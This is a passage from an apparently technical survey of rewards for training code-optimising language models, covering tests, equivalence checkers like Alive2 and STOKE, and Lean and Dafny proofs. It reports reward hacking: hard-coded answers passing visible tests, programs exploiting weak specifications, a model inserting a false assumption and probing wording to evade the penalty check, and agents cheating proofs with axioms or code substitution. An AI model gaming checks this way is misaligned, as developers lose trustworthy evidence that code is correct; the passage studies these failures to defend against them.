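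The training made a small model's own tests much more useful. On one set of contest problems, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.6% at the first attempt and only 5.8% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 attempts. After training, it solved 12.3% at the first attempt and 20.5% when choosing among 16. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model gained much more from its own tests, which raised its score on LiveCodeBench from 28.6% to 43.0% with 32 attempts. But filtering with the few examples published with the problems reached 46.0%, and adding the model's own tests raised this only to 46.2%.

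*ATGen* (2025) uses a trained tester as the source of the coder's reward. Its training curves show higher rewards than with other testers, but this is weak evidence on its own, since easy tests can also produce high rewards. *EvolveCoder* (2026) bases new tests on programs whose outputs differ for the same input. A difference proves that at least one program is wrong, but not which one, and programs with the same error produce the same output.

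For a speed reward, the developer can avoid most of this problem because the reference implementation already gives the right answer for any allowed input. The tester then only has to propose inputs. Shi and colleagues' agent proposes inputs without writing expected outputs, and a validator rejects any illegal inputs. If the reference and the validator are right, a bad tester may miss errors, but it cannot cause false rejections by stating wrong answers.

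An agent that tries to break programs can still miss many wrong ones. With the best language model that Shi and colleagues tried, the agent broke 64.8% of the programs known to be wrong. With that model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, it broke 23.8%. If half of the candidates that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, and the agent breaks 64.8% of those but no right ones, about 26% of the surviving candidates are still wrong.

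### What held-out tests add

Developers often hide some tests from the learner to catch programs that have memorised the others. Gabor and colleagues tried this with three commercial coding agents on hard LiveCodeBench problems. They hid a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. On the 145 problems with clear rules, the three agents produced a total of nine submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Five of these were hard-coded answers or rough guesses at the pattern, and four were genuine attempts to solve the problem.

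Gabor and colleagues count the four honest attempts as false alarms and conclude that hidden tests add little to a language model that reads the code and looks for cheating. For a correctness reward, however, the hidden tests correctly rejected these attempts, which missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Three other submissions are more worrying because they used a crude shortcut and still passed every test, visible and hidden. The hidden tests were drawn at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. Hiding tests protects against memorised answers but doesn't make the tests more varied.

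Hidden tests also lose value when developers reuse them, as the bounds for repeated submissions show. If developers keep the best-scoring of 50 trained versions, for example, they partly select for errors that those tests miss. It is safest to use one set of tests for rewards, another for choosing between versions, and a third only once, at the end. A test written to break a particular candidate should then stay in the reward set, because the next candidate will learn from it.

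Generators make it easy to produce new hidden tests. Wang and colleagues' generators, for example, produce a new batch whenever the developer changes the random seed. But if the generator never produces a zero, a learner can pass every new batch with the power-of-two shortcut.

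## Can an automatic equivalence checker supply the reward?

An equivalence checker needs no test inputs. It searches for any allowed input on which a candidate and the reference implementation differ, so it can find a failure on an input, such as zero, that nobody thought to test. For short pieces of integer code, checkers are already good enough to train a learner. A small language model trained with rewards from a checker went from usefully rewriting 16% of a set of test functions to 88%, counting only rewrites that the checker proved correct. The main difficulty is that a checker sometimes runs out of time, and training must then assign a reward to a candidate that may be right or wrong.

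### Two programs in one formula

To compare the two midpoint formulas, the checker names every intermediate result and lists what must hold if the programs disagree:

1. 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi
2. s = lo + hi, wrapped to 32 bits
3. m = s ÷ 2
4. d = hi − lo
5. n = lo + d ÷ 2
6. m ≠ n

An SMT solver then searches for values that satisfy all six lines. One solution is lo = hi = 2³⁰. The sum is 2³¹, which wraps to −2³¹, so m is −2³⁰ while n is 2³⁰. This counterexample proves that (lo+hi)/2 is wrong.

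If the developer adds a line limiting hi to a billion, the sum always fits and the solver reports that no solution exists. It also finds none for Bloch's repair, which halves the sum as an unsigned number, and this result covers about 2⁶¹ pairs of positions.

The first line of the query is part of the specification. Without it, the solver could reject Bloch's repair with the counterexample lo = 1 and hi = 0, for which the subtraction formula returns 1 and the repair returns 0. Binary search never needs a midpoint when lo is greater than hi.

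Solvers usually handle these queries by turning each 32-bit number into 32 unknown bits and each operation into a circuit of simple logical steps. The solver tries values for some bits, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Each contradiction rules out every input that shares the bits responsible for it, so a solver can cover 2⁶¹ inputs without trying each one. The checker can include a branch in the same formula by writing "r equals p if the condition holds, and q otherwise".

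Addition produces a small circuit, but multiplying two 64-bit numbers involves 4,096 products of single bits. The solver may reach its time limit on the resulting formula and return "unknown".

### STOKE

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, faced this speed problem when they built STOKE, which improves short pieces of x86 machine code by random search. STOKE repeatedly makes a random change, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and calculates

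cost = difference from the original's behaviour + estimated running time

The search keeps any change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some changes that raise the cost, with probability e^(−0.1 × increase), or about 37% for an increase of 10, so that it can pass through worse programs to reach better ones.

STOKE's behaviour term counts how many output bits a candidate gets wrong on the tests and adds penalties for errors such as invalid memory accesses. STOKE calls a solver-based validator only when the total is zero, and if the validator finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests. Ideally the validator would check every candidate, and the term would be 0 for those proved equivalent and 1 for the rest, but it managed well below 100 checks a second. An emulator ran nearly 500,000 tests a second, enough for about 15,000 candidates with 32 tests each.

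One phase of STOKE's search starts from random instructions and looks only for correct programs. Another starts from programs known to be correct and looks for faster ones. STOKE then times the candidates with the lowest costs and returns the fastest. For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, it found code that ran 1.6 times as fast as the code the gcc compiler produced at its highest standard optimization setting, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

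The final validation guarantees that the returned program matches the original if the validator's processor model and assumptions are correct. One assumption is that programs access the stack, a region of memory for temporary values, only at fixed distances from a known address. For 64-bit multiplication, the validator assumes only that the same inputs always give the same result. This cannot make it accept an incorrect program, but it means the validator cannot prove that a × b equals b × a.

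The penalties that guide the search have no such guarantee. Suppose STOKE is speeding up the subtraction formula for the midpoint, and all its tests come from small arrays. The formula (lo+hi)/2 passes them, but the validator rejects it and adds lo = hi = 2³⁰ as a test. On that test the formula returns −2³⁰ instead of 2³⁰. The two values differ in only one of their 32 bits, so the penalty for the error is one point. If the correct formula's extra subtraction also adds one point, the two formulas tie. STOKE would never return the wrong formula, but it could spend much of its time on variations of it.

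Schkufza and colleagues found a worse case in a program that rounds numbers up to the next power of two. For 37 the answer is 64, which in binary is a single 1 followed by zeros. A program that always returns 0 is therefore wrong by only one bit per test. A nearly correct program that omits the final step of adding 1 returns 63, which is wrong by seven bits. Starting from random instructions, STOKE failed to find a correct program for this task or for two similar ones.

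A misleading cost function only wastes time in a single search, but a learner trained on it can carry its bias into later searches. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to teach STOKE which kinds of change to try. On unseen tasks, this lowered the best cost STOKE reached from 60.9% to 40.2% of the starting cost. The behaviour term in the cost can come from either a validator or tests. If it comes from tests, the learner is rewarded for lowering the number of wrong bits, even when that leads away from correct programs.

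### Alive2 and undefined behaviour

Checking each output of a compiler against its input is called translation validation. The standard tool for LLVM is Alive2, which works on LLVM's intermediate representation, the language the compiler uses between source code and machine code. It checks for refinement instead of equality, because languages such as C leave the result of some operations undefined. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the conditions for a new program to refine an old one. For every input:

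- if the old program does something with no defined meaning, such as dividing by zero, the new one may do anything;
- if the old program returns "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless value, the new one may return anything but must not itself do something undefined;
- if the old program returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value.

In C, signed overflow is undefined, and LLVM normally represents its result as poison. If the reference is (lo+hi)/2, a candidate may therefore replace it with lo+(hi−lo)/2, which gives the same answer whenever lo+hi does not overflow. A check for equality would reject that repair because the two results can differ when lo+hi overflows.

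Replacing the reference with the faulty midpoint formula is invalid, because it would introduce poison where the reference returns an ordinary value. A harness that passed the two programs to Alive2 in the wrong order would accept the faulty formula.

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, so it is a sound verifier only for inputs that stay within that limit. If the limit is 8, a candidate that sums only the first eight elements of a list could pass, and it would be faster than a correct one on long lists. A higher limit catches more errors but makes the formula larger.

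The solver can fail even on short code. If an unsigned whole number x is divided by y, rounded down and multiplied by y, the result is never more than x. Liao and colleagues report that Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. Longer time limits often help little. According to Liao and colleagues, the original Alive2 study got less than 5% more results when it raised the time limit from one minute to five.

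### What Alive2 found in code that had passed tests

*LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite loops so that each instruction processes several numbers at once. Of 149 benchmark programs, 125 had a rewrite that passed tests comparing checksums of the outputs. Alive2, with additional techniques for this kind of code, proved 57 of them (38.2% of the 149) correct within its loop limit.

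Many of the rewrites that Alive2 did not prove were wrong, so the 38.2% that Ye and colleagues cite as a sign of how little it accepts understates its success on correct rewrites. Testing had shown 24 to be wrong, and Alive2 raised that number to 61, so at least 37 of the 125 rewrites that passed the tests, or 30%, were false acceptances. Alive2 left 31 rewrites undecided. Even if all 31 were correct, it would have proved 57 of 88 correct rewrites, or 65%.

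These results suggest caution about optimisers that learn from tests alone. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model whose machine code passed the tests for 96.0% of programs and ran 1.47 times as fast as gcc's on average. The pass rate doesn't measure how many of the passing programs an equivalence checker would have rejected.

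Adding a language model's opinion to a checker does not solve the problem. Ye and colleagues report a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM, which combines a language-model judge with a bounded model checker (a tool that, like Alive2, follows loops only up to a limit). *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly trains models to predict the verdict in cases that are hard for formal tools. Such a prediction may help a developer decide what to examine, but it does not prove equivalence.

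### Training with Alive2 in the reward

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, put Alive2 inside the training loop. Their learner, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives an unoptimised LLVM function and rewrites it. The task is to do the work of *instcombine*, a part of LLVM that replaces short groups of instructions with cheaper ones. The basic reward depends on Alive2's verdict and on b, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text resembles instcombine's output:

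| Candidate | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer format | b |
| Right format, but no proof of equivalence | 1 + b |
| Proved equivalent, but different from instcombine's version | 2 + b |
| Proved equivalent and identical to instcombine's version | 4 |

The similarity score b reaches 1 only for identical text, so an unproved candidate always scores less than 2 and a proved one at least 2. Including b helps a weak model improve before it can write correct code. But this reward ranks instcombine's version above any faster alternative, so Fang and colleagues used it only in the earlier stages of training.

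Training directly on this reward often failed because the model produced too few correct rewrites. Fang and colleagues therefore trained in stages:

1. They ran reinforcement learning once to collect the model's mistakes, together with Alive2's error messages.
2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on examples that contained a first attempt, a diagnosis if it was wrong, and the corrected code.
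3. They resumed reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the first attempt and its diagnosis. Correct code that the model also judged correct earned 1. Wrong code earned between 0.5 and 1 if the model recognised that it was wrong, depending on how closely its explanation matched Alive2's. A mistaken judgement earned 0.
4. They dropped the diagnoses and the comparison with instcombine, and rewarded speed.

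In the third stage, a model could in principle get the same reward for making a mistake and explaining it perfectly as for writing correct code. But correct code was easier to produce than a perfect explanation, so the model increasingly got the code right the first time.

The last stage uses a gated reward. A candidate gets 0 if Alive2 has not proved it equivalent or if it is no faster than the unoptimised code. Otherwise, with speedup u,

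reward = (the smaller of 1 and (u − 1) ÷ (U − 1))^γ

U is a speedup that instcombine exceeded on only a fifth of the training functions, and γ is a number above 1 that favours large gains. If U were 3 and γ were 2, a speedup of 2 would earn 0.25, while speedups of 3 and 10 would both earn 1. All candidates with a speedup of at least U therefore earn the same reward.

Fang and colleagues tested the models on 4,386 functions that they had kept out of training:

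| Alive2's result | Before training | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent and changed | 16.4% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Equivalent, but an exact copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Not equivalent | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 90% correct includes the copies. Whenever Alive2 could not prove a rewrite correct, the system kept the original function, so wrong rewrites reduced the speedup but did not introduce errors. With those originals included, the average speedup was 2.30, compared with 2.39 for instcombine. The model did better than instcombine on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%. These speedups come from adding up LLVM's estimated time for each instruction, not from running the code.

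The choice of test functions also favoured Alive2. Fang and colleagues excluded long functions and kept only those for which Alive2 could prove instcombine's own output correct. This removed wrong examples, which they say instcombine produces quite often, but it also removed functions that made Alive2 time out. The inconclusive rate is therefore probably higher than 1.5% for ordinary code.

Other systems use Alive2 only after training. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) fine-tuned a model to imitate Wyvern, an optimiser that delays calculating a function's arguments until the function uses them. Alive2 then checks each rewrite, and the model tries again after a failure. This gives the final code the same protection as in LLM-VeriOpt, but the model isn't trained on the verdicts. The model made fewer changes than Wyvern, and only 9.8% of its versions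 of the benchmark programs ran at least as fast as Wyvern's. The two systems' tasks are too different to show how much of the gap with LLM-VeriOpt comes from the training method.

### How should the reward treat "unknown"?

Fang and colleagues' formulas give credit for equivalence only when the solver proves it, so an undecided candidate scores the same as a wrong one. This prevents false acceptances but favours code that is easy to prove equivalent. Suppose a learner can choose between two changes that are always correct. The simple one gives a speedup of 1.2, and the solver always proves it. The more ambitious one gives a speedup of 3, but the solver proves it only 30% of the time. The ambitious change earns 0.9 on average and the simple one earns 1.2, so training favours the simple one. Training would favour the ambitious change only if the solver proved it more than 40% of the time.

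An exact copy of the reference is the easiest program to prove equivalent, and the untrained Qwen model produced one for more than half of the functions. Giving copies no reward, as LLM-VeriOpt does in its last stage, removes the incentive to copy, but the reward still favors small, safe changes.

Whether this preference is a fault depends on what happens to undecided candidates after training. If the developer's system always keeps the original program when it has no proof, an undecided candidate brings the user no speedup, so a reward of zero accurately reflects its practical value. If a person or a stronger checker will examine the undecided candidates later, a reward of zero undervalues them.

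Using tests whenever the solver returns "unknown" can reward wrong code that the solver failed to detect. Suppose a reference calculates a complicated 64-bit checksum of its input and does some extra work if the result equals one particular number. A candidate that leaves out both steps is faster but wrong. Random tests will almost never find an input with the right checksum, and the solver may run out of time before it finds one. The candidate then earns full credit for its speed, and training would make such programs more common.

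Liao and colleagues tested Alive2 on 60 loop-free rewrites with fixed number sizes, and it failed to decide 10 valid ones and only one invalid one. Most undecided programs may not be correct in other settings, because these rewrites came from LLVM's development records and the researchers chose half of them to be hard for a solver. The proportion could change quickly once a learner earned rewards for undecided code.

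A developer could instead leave undecided candidates out of the group when calculating advantages, so that training neither encourages nor discourages them directly. Wrong candidates would still get a negative advantage, so a model that is usually wrong might drift towards code the solver cannot decide. The developer should therefore track the share of undecided candidates during training. That share barely changed in LLM-VeriOpt, where undecided candidates earned no credit for equivalence.

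The time limit can also add noise. A solver might finish in nine seconds on an idle machine but miss a ten-second limit on a busy one, so identical programs would get different rewards. Limiting the solver's steps instead of its running time avoids this.

*Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that compilers waste many of a language model's improvements because symbolic checkers cover too little code. It divides the checking between the compiler and the running program. The reward would then have to include the time spent on checks, as with programs that check their own answers.

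### Loops, memory, floating point and threads

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, describes rigorous verification of all transformations at scale as resource-intensive and still an open problem. Some of the difficulty comes from properties of the code being verified.

STOKE avoids loops by optimising only the loop-free pieces of a program. It therefore could not move a repeated memory access out of the loop in a routine that doubles each number in a list, and its code ran slower than gcc's. Checking a loop for any number of repetitions requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass, and finding one is often the hard part.

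If two instructions access memory at addresses that depend on the input, the checker has to account for whether the addresses are equal. STOKE's validator adds a condition for every pair of memory accesses, so 100 accesses produce 4,950 conditions. It makes its assumption about the stack to keep this number down.

**Floating point.** Adding three floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so a check for exact equality would reject many useful rewrites. Ye and colleagues note that callers may only need a result to be within some tolerance. But a developer who allows a tolerance has to decide how errors may build up across many operations, and the solver has to model rounding at every step.

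STOKE's query models a program as a fixed sequence of instructions that turns one machine state into another. When two threads share memory, the result can also depend on the order in which their instructions run. Two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a query about one fixed order does not cover the others.

### Trivet: a language model writes the proof

Liao and colleagues built Trivet to handle some of the cases that Alive2 cannot. It uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to write a proof in Lean, the proof-checking program that Tomar used for matrix multiplication. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects each one, so GPT-5.5, unlike T-LLM's judge, does not decide the verdict. A bad proof can leave a rewrite undecided but cannot make an incorrect rewrite pass, as long as Lean and Trivet's description of LLVM's instructions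 are correct.

Trivet works on a proof and a refutation at the same time. For the proof, ordinary code splits the problem into cases, handles the ones where the old program's behaviour is undefined, and leaves gaps for the language model to fill. For the refutation, the model suggests specific inputs, and Trivet builds a Lean proof that the two programs behave incompatibly on them.

One of the paper's examples has a loop that first divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions. The new program simply divides n by a × b. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts with x = 33 and a count of 0, and both programs return 8. The invariant is

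count + (x ÷ b, rounded down) = n ÷ (a × b), rounded down

At the start, the sum is 0 + 8 = 8. After one subtraction, x is 29 and the sum is 1 + 7 = 8. When x falls below b, the division gives 0, so the count must equal the new program's answer. This argument covers any number of repetitions, whereas Alive2 would check only up to its repetition limit.

Trivet settled 147 of 148 rewrites taken or adapted from LLVM's development records, including 27 of 28 with loops. Some of its proofs cover every size of integer at once, which Alive2 cannot do. On 15 valid rewrites chosen to be hard for a solver, Alive2 proved 5 within two hours and Trivet proved all 15. But on 15 easy ones, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet averaged about eight minutes.

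The one failure involved replacing a loop that adds x to a total n times with the multiplication x × n. The two differ when x is poison and n is 0, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. Trivet's language model did not find this input in its five attempts.

Trivet is far too slow to check every candidate in training, but a developer could reserve it for those that Alive2 leaves undecided. Suppose a learner writes eight candidates for each of LLM-VeriOpt's 34,190 training functions, and Alive2 leaves 1.5% of them undecided, or about 4,100. Trivet averages roughly $1.47 and 11 minutes for a loop-free proof, so checking them would cost about $6,000 and take 32 days on one machine, or less than a day on 40. If the learner wrote more ambitious code, more candidates would be undecided and the cost would rise. Trivet also does not yet support memory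 operations, floating-point arithmetic or most loops, so many of those candidates would remain undecided.

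## Can the learner be required to prove its code correct?

An automatic equivalence checker has to find its own proof that two programs are equivalent, and it sometimes runs out of time. A developer can instead require the learner to submit a proof along with its program. A proof checker then accepts the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is usually much less work, so the learner does most of the work. The learner can search in any way, including guessing, because the only consequence of an invalid proof is that the learner gets no reward.

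A proof that code is correct covers every allowed input, whereas a certifying algorithm returns evidence that one answer is right. In 2026, researchers trained models to write small programs with proofs, and coding agents proved that faster versions of most functions in a benchmark were correct. But only the statement that the learner proves is guaranteed, so the developer has to choose that statement well.

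### Proofs in Lean and annotations in Dafny

In Lean, which Trivet also uses, the learner supplies a full proof and the kernel checks every step. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, require less detail. The learner annotates the program, and an SMT solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a Dafny program that searches a list a for a number x and returns a position i. Its specification has three clauses:

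1. i is between 0 and the length of the list;
2. if i is less than the length, the element at position i is x;
3. no element before position i is x.

If x is not in the list, these clauses force i to equal the length. The program starts at position 0 and moves forward until it finds x or reaches the end. To prove clause 3, the solver needs the learner to write an invariant stating that, at the start of each pass, no element before i is x. The solver must then prove three things, called proof obligations: the invariant is true at the start, each pass keeps it true, and it implies clause 3 when the search stops. Without the invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it is correct.

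Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. It also increases how much software a developer has to trust. A Lean user trusts the kernel that checks proofs, while a Dafny user trusts the solver and the code that translates programs into logic. The solver can also time out. Ma and colleagues give Dafny 30 seconds and count a timeout as a failure, but the learner can respond by adding annotations that make the proof easier for the solver.

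### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose the developer forgets clause 3 of the search specification. A program that always returns the length of the list now passes, because clause 2 applies only when i is less than the length. This program never looks at the elements, so it is faster than any real search, and a speed reward would favour it. A better proof checker would not help, because the program meets the specification.

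Tan found a similar problem after training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dafny versions of programming exercises. A verified program earned 1, a program that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. Programs also earned 0 if they changed the specification or told Dafny to assume something false. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But when Tan read some of the programs, one task required only that the result was not negative, and the model's program met that requirement by returning 0.

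Tan examined only five held-out tasks at each checkpoint, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from weak specifications. Tan then had a language model rate the tasks in a larger collection and kept the 1,149, out of 2,334, whose specifications seemed faithful and not trivial. Training on these raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but it had fallen to 0.097 by the end. The tasks Tan kept were probably also harder, so the lower scores don't directly measure how much the model had exploited weak specifications before.

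The risk is greater if the learner also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) trains a model to write specifications for existing Dafny code, with a reward that depends on whether the verifier confirms that the code meets them. On its own, such a reward would fully reward "ensures true", which every program satisfies. "Requires false" is equally useless, because no input can satisfy it. *SpecRL* (2026) gives both a reward of zero, since a model may otherwise learn to prefer them to meaningful specifications that fail verification. Banning only these two phrases would still allow other weak specifications, such as "the result is not negative".

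Specifications can be wrong even after careful human review. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 43 Lean software repositories and reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand. They also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that several contradicted one another, and this exposed errors the reviewers had missed. Such proofs cannot reveal a specification that is too weak, because a program that returns 0 may meet it without any contradiction.

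### Training on the verifier's feedback

Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs and their annotations for fixed specifications. The model could call the verifier and revise its work for up to 20 turns. Training raised its success rate on 124 held-out tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%.

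The difference comes from partial credit. A pass-or-fail reward provides no information when every candidate in a group fails, so Ma and colleagues score each candidate by the share of proof obligations that the verifier can prove. They count the obligations in the specification before training, so a learner cannot raise its score by adding easy ones. Each category has a weight, such as 1 for the program's final guarantees and 0.5 for safety conditions like staying within a list. If a candidate proves one of two guarantees and all four safety conditions, its score is

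(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Suppose four candidates all fail, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the model learns to write programs like the first.

Partial credit creates a new risk, because a learner might gain more by changing the specification or assuming the conclusion than by attempting an honest proof. Ma and colleagues therefore check every submission for both and adjust the score:

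| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should prove | −2 or less |

Before training on the Dafny tasks, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed these checks, depending on the size of the model. The rate fell to near zero for the largest model. In one episode, the model identified that the specification was impossible to meet and inserted an assumption that made the program verify. After receiving the penalty, it assessed whether different wording would get past the check. The check for assumptions searches for a list of forbidden constructs, so it would miss any that its developers had left off the list.

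The success rates are probably a little optimistic, because Ma and colleagues used the same held-out tasks to choose the best version of the model. This does not easily explain the advantage over the pass-or-fail reward, because the advantage is large and they chose the best version of the pass-or-fail model in the same way. The trained model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Verus tasks, although its training included neither Rust nor Verus.

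Tan had less success with feedback over several turns. A 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts at each task improved from 5.4% to 31.1% on the filtered Dafny tasks. But in the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the model had mostly learned to write better first drafts and rarely repaired a failed proof. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) addresses the shortage of training tasks by having a model propose new ones and solve them in Verus. The verifier keeps incorrect solutions out of the training data, but it does not ensure that the proposed tasks are worth solving. The paper finds that the tasks' difficulty and diversity are important to the method's success.

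None of these rewards measures speed, so a correct but slow program receives the full reward. A proof can also be about the wrong program. Ma and colleagues trained a model on SWE-Proof, where each specification describes how a real Python project should behave once a reported bug is fixed. The model's success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%, but it was verifying separate programs that represented the required behaviour, not the projects' own code. When the model also had to fix the project, it wrote a verified program for up to 88.1% of the bugs, but its fixes passed the project's hidden tests for at most 72.5%.

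### Using the old program as the specification

In another of Tan's tasks, the specification required the result to equal the output of a function that came with the task. The model's program called that function. Tan counts this as a leak, because the model avoided working out the algorithm. For an optimiser, though, a function that already gives the right answer makes a good specification. Calling it is correct but brings no speedup, so a learner has to write something faster to get a higher reward.

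Ye and colleagues base their study of verified optimisation on this idea. An agent receives a Lean function f and must write a faster function f′, together with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the harness measures the speedup. This is a gated reward with a proof checker as the verifier. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not train a model on this reward, so the results show what a capable agent can achieve under these rules, but not how a learner would change during training.

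The first test of this used the 189 reference implementations in Verina, a collection of small Lean tasks that puts correctness ahead of speed. The agent produced a faster, proved version of 156 functions, 21 of them on a second attempt. The geometric mean speedup was 1.851 and the median 1.117, with functions that didn't improve counted as 1. Most gains were small, and only 71 functions became more than 1.25 times as fast, 38 of those more than twice as fast.

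A few very large gains raise the mean. The largest speedup, 128,292, came from replacing a term-by-term sum with a formula, and without that function the mean would be about 1.74. Other rewrites depended on facts about the problem. One function looks for an element that fills more than half of a list, and the agent's version stops as soon as any count passes half the length. The proof justifies stopping early by showing that the counts of two different elements cannot add up to more than the length.

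### From recursion to a table

One Verina function finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, the longest rising sequence that can be left after deleting some elements. For 2, 5, 3, 4, the answer is 3, from 2, 3, 4. The reference tries both taking and skipping each number larger than the last one taken, so it explores about a billion combinations on a rising list of 30 numbers.

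The agent's version works backwards and records, for each number, the length of the longest rising sequence that starts there:

1. The 4 gets 1, because nothing follows it.
2. The 3 gets 2, because it can come before the 4.
3. The 5 gets 1, because no later number is larger.
4. The 2 gets 3, which is one more than the largest value after it.

The answer is the largest value in the table. For 30 numbers, this takes fewer than 500 steps. On the study's 261 test inputs, the running time fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.3 milliseconds, a speedup of about 4,468 times.

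The proof has to connect two programs that store different information. The reference stores the last number taken, p, while the other program stores a table with one entry for each position in the list. The agent therefore proved more generally that, for every list and every p, the reference's result equals the largest table value at any position whose number is greater than p, or 0 if there is no such position.

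For an empty list, both sides are 0. Now suppose the statement holds for some list, and add a number x to the front. If x is larger than p, the reference either takes x, which gives 1 plus the result for the rest of the list with x as the last number taken, or skips x and keeps p, whichever gives the larger result. The table compares the same two results. If x is not larger than p, both programs ignore it. The statement therefore holds for the longer list, and by induction for every list. It has to cover every p because taking x changes the last number taken. The original problem is the case before any number is taken, when any x is allowed.

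If the agent's version had also allowed equal numbers to follow each other, it would have passed every test on lists without repeats, but the proof would have failed in the case where x equals p.

### A fast version with a fallback

Some optimisations are correct only for certain inputs, such as short or sorted lists. Ye and colleagues describe a way to use them without weakening the guarantee. The learner writes a specialised function g and a condition P that a program can test, and proves that g(x) = f(x) whenever P(x) holds. The guarded replacement is then

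h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds; otherwise f(x)

This returns the same output as the reference on every input, but it must test the condition on every call. Suppose the reference takes 100 milliseconds, the specialised version g takes 20, and the test takes 5. If 90% of inputs meet the condition, the average time is 33 milliseconds, a speedup of about 3. If only 10% meet it, the speedup is 1.03. When the calling code already guarantees the condition, the developer can drop the test and use g alone.

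A guard can also inflate the measured speed. If a learner knows the timing inputs, it can store their answers in a table and call the reference for everything else. The learner can prove this program correct on every input, but the program is fast only on the inputs in the table. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the timing inputs from the agent. They did not test specialisation to a known workload, although the agent added some simple fast paths. For example, one function for powers of ten became 9.29 times as fast on its test inputs, which included the exponent zero, because the agent made it return immediately in that case.

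### Applications translated into Lean

Most software is not written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built AQUEDUCT, a tool that uses coding agents to translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. Three agents translate each program using different strategies. Other agents look for inputs on which the translations behave differently from the original or from each other. Ordinary code then selects the translation that best matches the original, and repair agents work on the remaining differences.

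The optimising agent then chose which functions to rewrite in 17 translated programs. It produced 92 proved rewrites, all faster than the Lean functions they replaced, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.864. Whole programs improved much less. Of 51 application scenarios, 47 ran faster, and the mean speedup was 1.120, about what one would expect if the rewritten functions took up 23% of the running time.

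These speedups are relative to other Lean programs. The optimised programs were faster than the original C, C++, Go or Rust programs in only 3 of the 51 scenarios, and on average they took nearly seven times as long. As one alternative, Ye and colleagues suggest using Aeneas, a tool that translates part of Rust into Lean. An agent could prove that the Lean translations of two Rust functions are equal, and users could then run the faster Rust version directly, but the developer would have to trust the translation.

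### What the proof leaves uncovered

The optimiser's proofs show that each rewrite equals the Lean translation, so any mistakes in the translation remain in the rewrite. Only differential testing checks the translation against the original program. Across 40 repositories, AQUEDUCT's translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.17% when a single agent did the translation. For 7zip, a file-compression program, the figure was 62.74%.

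For example, suppose a Go program calculates a midpoint as (lo+hi)/2 with 32-bit integers. Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no size limit, so a translation that used them would never overflow. The two programs would differ only on enormous lists, which tests are unlikely to include. In this case the translation is better than the original, but tests could miss a harmful difference just as easily.

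The harness also has to check that the learner has not cheated in the proof. A learner could add an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) declaring the two functions equal. It could also use a Lean feature that tells the compiler to run different code from the definition in the proof. It would then prove that an exact copy of the reference equals the reference, while users ran a fast, wrong function.

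To prevent this, Ye and colleagues put each submission into a fresh copy of the repository, allow only three standard axioms, and ban code substitutions. They also require the kernel to check every step itself, because Lean otherwise lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. These precautions are necessary because, in Ye, Lou and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest agent's submissions counted as cheating for 14% of the specifications it failed to prove. Even with these checks, the developer has to trust the kernel, as well as the compiler, standard library and runtime that turn the Lean definition into a working program.

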